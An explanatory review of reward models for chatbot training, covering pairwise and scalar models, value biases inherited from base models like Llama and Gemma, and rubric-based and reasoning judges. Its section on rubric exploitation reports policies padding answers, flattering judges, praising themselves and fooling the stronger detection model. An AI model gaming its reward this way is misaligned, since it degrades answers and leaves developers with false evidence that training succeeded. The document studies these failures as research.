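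Pairwise models take more computation than ordinary reward models and are not clearly more accurate. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 scores from an ordinary reward model, but comparing every pair takes 120 judgements. In DeepSeek's tests, reported in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a 27-billion-parameter pairwise model averaged 69.0% across four benchmarks, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size averaged 68.6%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that their pairwise models were less accurate than their scoring models on RewardBench. Pairwise models that wrote out their reasons reached 88.1%, and ones that only named the winner reached 90.0%. The researchers trained the pairwise models on fewer than 7,000 examples, and a larger dataset might have changed the result.

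Pairwise models can also produce cycles by mistake. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found that GPT-4o's choices formed cycles 4.7% of the time, Llama-4's 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's 15.3%. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), cycles generally became more common as the chatbots being compared got closer in quality, and a weaker judge produced more of them. This suggests that many of the cycles were errors on close calls. A single score rules out cycles, which helps when they are errors. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this restriction a decisive disadvantage, because real preferences may also contain cycles.

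A pairwise model would get Xing's example right. Labellers preferred A to both B and C, so a policy trained by Nash learning would choose A, while Bradley-Terry training ranks B first. But Xing points out that a pairwise model learns what people chose, which may differ from what they would have chosen with more attention. If B's formatting had led most labellers to pick it over A, the pairwise model would also have learned to rank B above A.

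## How much of the score comes from the underlying language model?

Two studies led by researchers at the University of Oxford found that reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama disagree consistently, even when trained on exactly the same preference pairs. The disagreements go beyond harmless differences of scale, so the scores reflect more than what the labellers preferred.

### Scoring every one-word answer

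A language model has a fixed vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, so researchers can test every possible one-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every token, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

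One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and also scored "wonder" and "hope" highly. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. However, the Llama-based model scored "freedom" only slightly higher than "LOVE", at 3.359 versus 3.250. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted 53% chance that people would choose "freedom" over "LOVE".

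The bottom of the lists differed more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave many of its lowest to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues read this as a sign that one model had learned more about harmlessness and the other more about helpfulness. But both were trained on the same preference pairs, so the data alone cannot explain the difference.

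Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The labels are a likely source here, because such words may appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that labellers reject. In a second test, the researchers compared the models' scores with 1.8 million votes from a website where users rank people, things and concepts against each other. "Black people" came about 200th of some 7,500 items in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the average model ranking. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

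Other results also suggest that the language model influences the score. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for this, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". Preference labels don't mark common words as better, but a language model learns how common words are during pretraining.

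Reward models built on the same language model ranked the tokens more similarly, but this effect was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level once the analysis included each model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and the Llama-based ones had 8 billion or fewer, so the comparison could not fully separate the effect of the base model from the effects of size and overall ability.

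### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with word lists that psychologists had validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, or relationships with other people, with words such as "love" and "friends". The researchers scored these words on ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

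On the "best" prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the "worst" prompts, both differences reversed. This suggests that the rankings depend on what the prompt asks, because a model that scored "freedom" highly in any context would have ranked it highly on both kinds of prompt.

The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If two bell curves are this far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.67 and 2.33 on average, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models).

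A second set of word lists, covering moral values, gave less consistent results. On the "best" prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the "worst" prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, so those differences may have little to do with what the models rate as good.

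### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The same split appears in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each word as an answer to the prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed for the "worst" prompts. The split appeared in both the chat versions and the pretrained versions, which had not been trained on human preferences.

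To compare the two models across all tokens, the researchers treated the difference between them as an implicit reward, as in DPO. The plain log-ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · log(q / p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gave it 50%, the score would be 0.275 × 2.30, or about 0.63. A stray symbol with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion would have a much larger ratio, but its score would be practically zero.

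In the comparison of the two chat models, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size. These results all come from a single prompt, but they make it unlikely that the difference is a quirk of one small model.

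### Training on identical labels

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. One dataset had about 77,000 pairs, and they took samples of roughly 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another.

With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. The labels narrowed it by raising "families" and "marriages" in the Llama-based model's ranking and "choice" in the Gemma-based model's. But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, when part of the gap still remained. The source dataset made little difference, but using more pairs narrowed the gap further, and it took about 100,000 to largely remove it.

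The reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, however, favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others did not shrink during training on the 77,000 pairs, and was still there after training on 106,000 pairs.

The controlled runs involved far fewer preference pairs than the 26 million used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The researchers did find a large gap between two public models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, the developer trained both with a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which could also preserve its other tendencies. The "love" and "freedom" models were trained the same way, so the best-known example may overstate how much of those tendencies remains after ordinary training.

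The controlled runs are similarly limited because they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the weights inherited from the base model and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence.

### What the labels leave open

Preference data constrains a reward model's scores only on the kinds of answer it covers. If no pair in the data bears on whether love is better than freedom, the model can fit every label perfectly whichever word it scores higher. It still gives each word a score, and that score depends on how the base model represents the words.

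Suppose two reward models learn to put a weight of 2 on one number in the hidden state, because that number is high for the answers people chose. In the first base model, this number is 0.6 for "love" and 0.4 for "freedom", and in the second the values are swapped. The first reward model then scores "love" 0.4 higher, and the second scores "freedom" 0.4 higher, even though they learned the same weight from the same labels. This is a plausible account of how reward models inherit such differences from their base models, but Christian and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals to confirm it.

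Reward models trained on the same labels can choose different answers if they start from different language models. In an earlier experiment at Google, reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same labels. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out examples from the same data. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two reward models from different copies disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same copy agreed more often.

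Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar limit when training chatbots directly. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. Training on one group's answers shifted the chatbots' opinions on questions the data covered and, to a lesser extent, on questions it did not.

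Ordinary supervised training on an even mixture of both groups' answers removed an existing political lean, but DPO left it almost unchanged. Evenly split labels push the gap in reward between the two answers towards zero. DPO's implicit reward measures change from the starting model, so a gap of zero preserves that model's lean. A scalar reward model trained on the same labels would learn equal scores for the two answers, so balanced labels can correct its lean, but only on the questions they cover.

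### Dialect and the limits of one-word tests

People rarely ask chatbots for one-word answers, and a reward model may treat a word differently inside a longer text. Christian and colleagues (2025) also searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar themes, but many of the sequences were ungrammatical.

Results from the one-word test may not hold for longer text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) used the test on ten reward models and found that words specific to African American Language and other dialects scored higher than words specific to standard American English. When the words appeared in full reasoning problems, the direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard American English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American Language.

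The test on full problems changed the dialect of the prompt and kept the answer the same. Scores for different prompts are not reliably comparable, so the score gaps are weak evidence about which answers a policy would learn to give. Still, the underlying language model does not seem to be a fixed source of dialect bias, because the average gap changed direction between two related reward models, one built on a base version of Llama 8B and the other on an instruction-tuned version.

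In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated the prompt and both answers into African American Language, then checked whether reward models still picked the answer that people preferred. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points across 17 models. Mire and colleagues suggest unrepresentative labellers and preference data as possible causes. The base model is at least as likely a cause of this drop, since Elle found that pretrained models are much worse at predicting African American Language, giving each token a probability about 43% lower on average than in the standard English version.

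It is less clear whether reward models penalise African American Language itself. All 17 models scored standard English higher when software had translated the texts into the dialect, but such translations can sound unnatural. On pairs written by people, nine models scored African American Language significantly higher and six scored it significantly lower, although these texts had no prompt.

### Political leanings

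The strongest evidence that political bias can come from somewhere other than the labels is an experiment whose labeled data had almost no political content. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements about subjects such as school science and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the small amount of political content they found. They then used the models to score about 14,000 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

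The researchers do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which topics are political. Another possibility is that some partisan statements make factual claims, so rewarding accuracy favours one side on certain topics. Style explained the result on only one of the four datasets. The left lean was strongest on subjects such as climate and labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. All the models came from one family, Pythia, so the experiment cannot show whether models built on a different base would lean another way.

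Fulay and colleagues also found a left-leaning bias in three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. These models differed in both labels and base models, so either could have caused the bias.

By contrast, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found similar results across reward models with several different base models. It turned seven reward models' scores into a spread of answers to American opinion surveys and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The closest matches were people from the South and people with less formal education. The order of the groups, from closest match to most distant, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. This makes the choice of base model an unlikely explanation and suggests a cause the models share. That cause could be similar training data. It could also be the method, because a model whose scores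 are close together has a nearly even spread of answers, which will match whichever groups are most divided.

### Languages and stereotypes

The base model is a more likely source of score differences between languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that two reward models built on Llama and Gemma were biased towards English, while one built on Qwen3 gave its most consistent scores when the prompt was in Chinese. The researchers attribute the English bias to mostly English pretraining data. But the Qwen3-based model was also trained on different preference data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the base model.

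Labels may have more influence on stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models on pairs of sentences, one of which repeated a stereotype. Leading models usually scored the stereotype lower than the other sentence if it concerned race or religion, but higher if it concerned gender or occupation. Models with better RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes. One explanation is that safety data contains many examples of racial and religious prejudice but fewer of everyday assumptions about women and men, so training on it would leave the gender associations from pretraining in place. The study did not check the training data for this.

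### From the reward model to the chatbot

Christian and colleagues did not train any chatbots with their reward models, so they could not show how much of the difference between Llama and Gemma would carry over to a chatbot's answers. The Google experiment offers some evidence that such differences could carry over. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model, the other reward models increasingly disagreed about its answers, especially those built on a different pretrained copy. The policy was adapting to the peculiarities of the model that scored it. But the pretrained copies differed only by random seed, and the experiment did not measure values.

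A chatbot also inherits tendencies from its own base model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots balance honesty against kindness, for example when a friend asks about a bad cake. They trained chatbots with every combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. The choice of base model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the algorithm. This result applies only to the chatbot's base model, because every run that used a separate reward model used the same one.

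Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same model family, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The two would then tend to share leanings, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point would also keep the policy close to it. To measure the reward model's contribution, researchers would need to train copies of one policy with reward models that differ only in their base model. They would also need to use the same training algorithm throughout, because *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) found that different algorithms can produce different values from identical preference data.

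## Do written criteria and reasoning judges make the reward less subjective?

A reward score doesn't show why one answer beat another, and comparison labels don't record the reason either, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Many developers therefore have a language model judge answers against written criteria.

### The case for a stated standard

If a chatbot keeps adding legal disclaimers to recipes, a developer who uses written criteria can look for the one that rewards disclaimers and delete it. With a scalar reward model, the developer has to guess which labels led to this behavior, collect new comparisons and train again. If the company publishes its criteria, outsiders can also read them and object.

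*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a rubric to educational testing. It defines a rubric's criteria as explicit, organised, separate from one another and specific enough for different evaluators to check independently.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore aim to be a good assistant, which may differ from being what a particular user or the average labeller likes. When a labeller picks the less harmful of two answers, the choice is evidence about what harmlessness requires, but it does not define the standard. In their view, RLHF already works this way, although people often describe it as recovering a reward function that a person already has.

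InstructGPT fits this description, since OpenAI told its labellers which qualities to prioritise. The argument also explains why a developer might reject flattery even if most users vote for it. It is less helpful when people disagree about the role, such as whether a good assistant should comfort a student who has failed an exam or offer a revision timetable. Writing down either norm makes the choice visible but doesn't make people agree with it.

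### Principles, critiques and scores

Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, was an early use of written criteria in training. A language model used a short list of principles to criticise and revise answers and then choose the less harmful of two answers. These choices replaced human labels for harmfulness, but Anthropic still used them to train an ordinary reward model, which gave scores without reasons.

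A generative reward model writes out its reasons each time it scores an answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DeepSeek-GRM. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it writes principles suited to that prompt, uses them to critique the answers, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

Much of the judge's training uses ordinary preference data. When it compares several answers, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives the top score to the answer that the dataset marks as best, and −1 otherwise. This makes principles that lead to the labelled winner more likely, so the labellers' tastes still influence the criteria.

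A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles on each run, so the researchers run it several times, shuffle the order of the answers and add up the scores. If answer A gets 7, 8 and 6 and answer B gets 7, 7 and 6, the first run is a tie but A wins 21 to 20 overall. A second model, itself a scalar reward model, can then predict which critiques are sound, so that only the half it rates highest are counted. The average score on four benchmarks was 69.9 with one run, 71.0 with 32 runs and 72.8 with the filter.

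Asking a model to write its own principles did not always help. GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult chat questions was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the labelled answer.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric judge marks each criterion as met or unmet and takes a weighted average. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, write the score as

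s(x, y) = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here a_k is 1 if answer y meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, w_k is the weight of that criterion, and K is the number of criteria. Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the judge marks two answers as follows.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Cautious weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to see a doctor | Met | Unmet | 3 | 1 |
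| Describes treatment at home | Unmet | Met | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | Unmet | Met | 1 | 1 |

With the cautious weights, A scores 3/5 = 0.6 and B scores 2/5 = 0.4. With equal weights, A scores about 0.33 and B about 0.67. The winner changes even though the judge's verdict on every criterion stays the same.

Yes-or-no marks also produce many ties. For example, three equally weighted criteria allow only four possible scores. Jiang and colleagues instead score each criterion as the judge's probability that it is met minus its probability that it is unmet. A 90% probability that the criterion is met gives a score of 0.8, and a 60% probability gives 0.2.

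Researchers also train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. After a warm-up stage, both learn from preference pairs alone, and the rubric writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to score the preferred answer higher. These rubrics summarise the labellers' choices in readable form, so they are no more independent of the labellers than a scalar score is.

When a judge gives graded scores, equal weights don't guarantee that criteria have equal influence. Suppose the judge gives "includes a phone number" an average of 0.95 when the criterion is met and 0.05 when it isn't, but gives "is engaging" 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the first criterion then raises the total 4.5 times as much as meeting the second. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that these gaps do vary between criteria. Equalising the gaps made the results worse. With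 one small judge, the share of answer groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise around it. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better.

### The policy as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of open models, describes how DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the usual method was to train a scalar reward model on many human labels. DeepSeek replaced this with rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model.

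The policy judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write and to judge. According to DeepSeek, this produces robust scores with only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

Using fewer human labels makes the reward depend more on the model's own judgement. If the model has learned a false medical claim, it may include it in an answer and then mark that answer as accurate. A separate judge might make the same error, but it would have a chance of catching it. The combined design may have an advantage because its judge keeps learning as the policy changes, whereas a fixed reward model increasingly has to score unfamiliar text.

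### Generative and scalar models compared

The DeepSeek-GRM researchers also trained a scalar model from the same base model, Gemma 2 27B, using all the training data compatible with it. They tested both models on RewardBench, both parts of PPE, and RMB, another general benchmark.

| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one run |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| PPE, human preference | 68.3 | 64.7 |
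| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |

The generative model had the higher average, but the scalar model was better at identifying correct answers and at predicting users' votes.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that an advantage in ranking answers may not carry over to training. They trained a generative and a scalar reward model on the same data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model ranked answers much better, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used the two models to train policies. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and for a generative judge this is usually the probability it gives to its verdict. After the judge writes out its reasons, that probability is often close to 1, whether the better answer wins narrowly or clearly.

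One solution is to have the judge compare the policy's answers with one another and reward each answer for its number of wins, so four answers might get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the verdicts form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A), the method looks for an order that contradicts as few verdicts as possible. The trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

Scalar models also do well in comparisons of public models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork series on five benchmarks. It averaged 76.5, ahead of six open generative models, including a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM at 65.2. The paper's own generative model, Mix-GRM, scored 79.4. Mix-GRM applies many criteria to questions of taste, and first generates its own solution to questions with a right answer.

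In an early version of Mix-GRM, training the judge only to consider many criteria raised its accuracy on preference tasks from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on correctness tasks from 72.2% to 70.2%. A longer list of criteria can therefore make a judge worse at identifying correct answers.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reason Only When Needed* that an 8-billion-parameter scalar model and a 7-billion-parameter judge that reasons first both averaged 70.1 on RM-Bench. The scalar model scored higher when style favoured the right answer (89.0 to 79.5), and the reasoning judge scored higher when style favoured the wrong one (59.5 to 46.6). The models differ in more than their use of reasoning, but the pattern suggests that writing out reasons can make a judge less sensitive to style. A 14-billion-parameter version of the judge averaged 76.4.

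The scalar models in these public comparisons are old. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model from 2025 scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 82.7 for Mix-GRM. The two figures come from different papers, but differences in testing methods alone are unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Large general models can also score highly as judges. Zhang and colleagues report 93.8 for Gemini 3 Flash.

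Benchmark accuracy may not be enough to choose between kinds of reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but led to better policies when used for training.

### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

Written criteria make a score open to dispute only if the judge's reasons affect its verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge to write criteria, compare two answers on each criterion and choose a winner. They used human feedback to check both its final choices and its judgements on individual criteria.

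| Training | Correct final choices | Correct judgements on criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example evaluations | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Followed by rewards for the final choice only | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Followed by rewards for the final choice and each criterion, with guidance on choosing criteria | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final choice made the judge better at picking the winner and worse at explaining it. A judge can pick an answer because it is longer, mark every criterion in that answer's favour, and still earn the full reward if that answer is the labelled winner. To discourage this, the researchers trained a second model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the final choice, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model.

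Even after this training, about a third of the judgements on individual criteria were wrong, so a developer who reads them to learn why an answer scored well will often get a false explanation.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Rubric rewards can also be overoptimised. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

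With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

The wrong marks fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not the dose. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

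Even with a strong judge, training made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the criteria in the training data rewarded including something, so adding text could raise the score and seldom lowered it. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so their overall preference could be mistaken, but a decline in factual accuracy is hard to attribute to taste.

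In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same divergence on the harder HealthBench questions. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. They blame criteria that stay fixed throughout training, especially generic ones such as "well-organized". A policy could satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

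Other exploits influence the judge directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among them. An answer that describes itself as thorough may convince a judge that it meets a criterion for thoroughness.

A judge that reasons before scoring can also be fooled. In *Checking the Checkers*, policies trained against such judges produced answers that also fooled the stronger model researchers used to detect exploitation. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. A developer who relied on the stronger model would have concluded that training went well.

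### Proposed fixes

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always counts toward the reward. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. Late in training, the change raised the stronger judge's average score for an 8-billion-parameter policy from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions. The science score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

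Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address the incentive to add text. An ordinary rubric score measures recall, or how much of the desired content an answer includes. They add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and combine the two:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the opposite. When β is 1, a padded answer with recall of 0.9 and precision of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.54/1.2 = 0.45. A tighter answer with recall of 0.8 and precision of 0.7 gets 1.12/1.5, or about 0.75. An ordinary rubric score would have favoured the padded answer.

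On medical questions, a policy trained on recall alone beat the original model in 10.6% of comparisons, and one trained on the combined reward won 68.0%. Its answers covered about as much of the rubric and were much shorter. The method relies on a language model to decide which sentences are necessary. The candidate judges agreed only moderately with stronger models on this, though they agreed more on factual correctness.

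Developers can also update the rubric as new exploits appear or add criteria that penalise known faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the formula, an answer gains points for avoiding a fault that has a negative weight. They also suggest deciding when to stop training by comparing how likely the policy is to produce certain answers with and without the rubric in its context. In their runs, the two likelihoods were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

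### Who writes the criteria and how judges read them

Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, while language models wrote those in RubricHub, which Mahmoud, Yang and Ryu's teams used for training. A physician can defend a criterion by pointing to medical practice. A language model's criterion may be just as sensible, but it can also reflect values the model learned in pretraining, and nobody may have considered whether it deserves its weight.

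Vaguely worded criteria leave more room for judgement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) compares how researchers asked language models to rate "fluency" on one summarisation benchmark. The benchmark's human annotators had scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study used a scale from 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice, while another gave no definition. The paper also cites evidence that language models often apply their own interpretation even when the prompt defines the criterion, and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

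Specific criteria don't remove disagreement either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A judge may also give a quality more or less weight than people do. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 automated judges with those of people using AI to write code. It identified qualities that distinguished the answers, such as clarity and error handling, and estimated how much each one affected the choices. When the AI was completing code, judges gave more weight than people did to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. In chats about code, judges preferred longer explanations and people preferred shorter ones. Jha's finding that language models agree more with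 crowdworkers than with experts also suggests that judges don't apply a standard neutrally.

### Verdicts that change with the order

Some verdicts depend on which answer comes first. Mittal and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and measured accuracy in two ways. The first measure counted only the pairs on which a judge gave a valid verdict and chose the same answer both times. The second covered all pairs and appears to have counted the rest as failures, since some judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The two measures differed by 8 to 24 percentage points for most general models and by 10 to 45 for models trained specifically as judges.

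If so, dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of pairs with a valid, consistent verdict. For GPT-5 on code completion, 54.2 divided by 62.7 is 0.86, so about 14% of its verdicts were invalid or changed with the order. That rate was about 24% for GPT-5 on requests to edit code, and about 70% for Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small specialised judge, on chats about code.

The two scalar-score models in the study had no such gap because their scores did not depend on the order of the answers. Rubric judges that mark one answer at a time also avoid the problem. A judge that compares answers can do so in both orders and count the result as a tie if its choice changes. These methods would not correct a preference for long explanations, which stays the same in either order.

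### What verifiable rewards leave to judgement

A verifiable reward such as a unit test needs no judge, so its result doesn't depend on the order of the answers or on anyone's idea of fluency. But someone has to choose the tests, and a program can pass all of them while being hard to read. The people in Mittal and colleagues' study cared about clarity as well as function, so a reward based only on tests would not measure part of what they wanted.

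A final-answer check in mathematics similarly does not detect faulty reasoning. That may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but it would matter to a student trying to learn the method.

Developers also decide how much to penalize a correct answer for its length. DeepSeek trained its V4 models to work at three levels of effort, with a different length penalty at each. A mechanical check can confirm that a short solution and a long one both reach the right result, but DeepSeek had to choose the size of each penalty.
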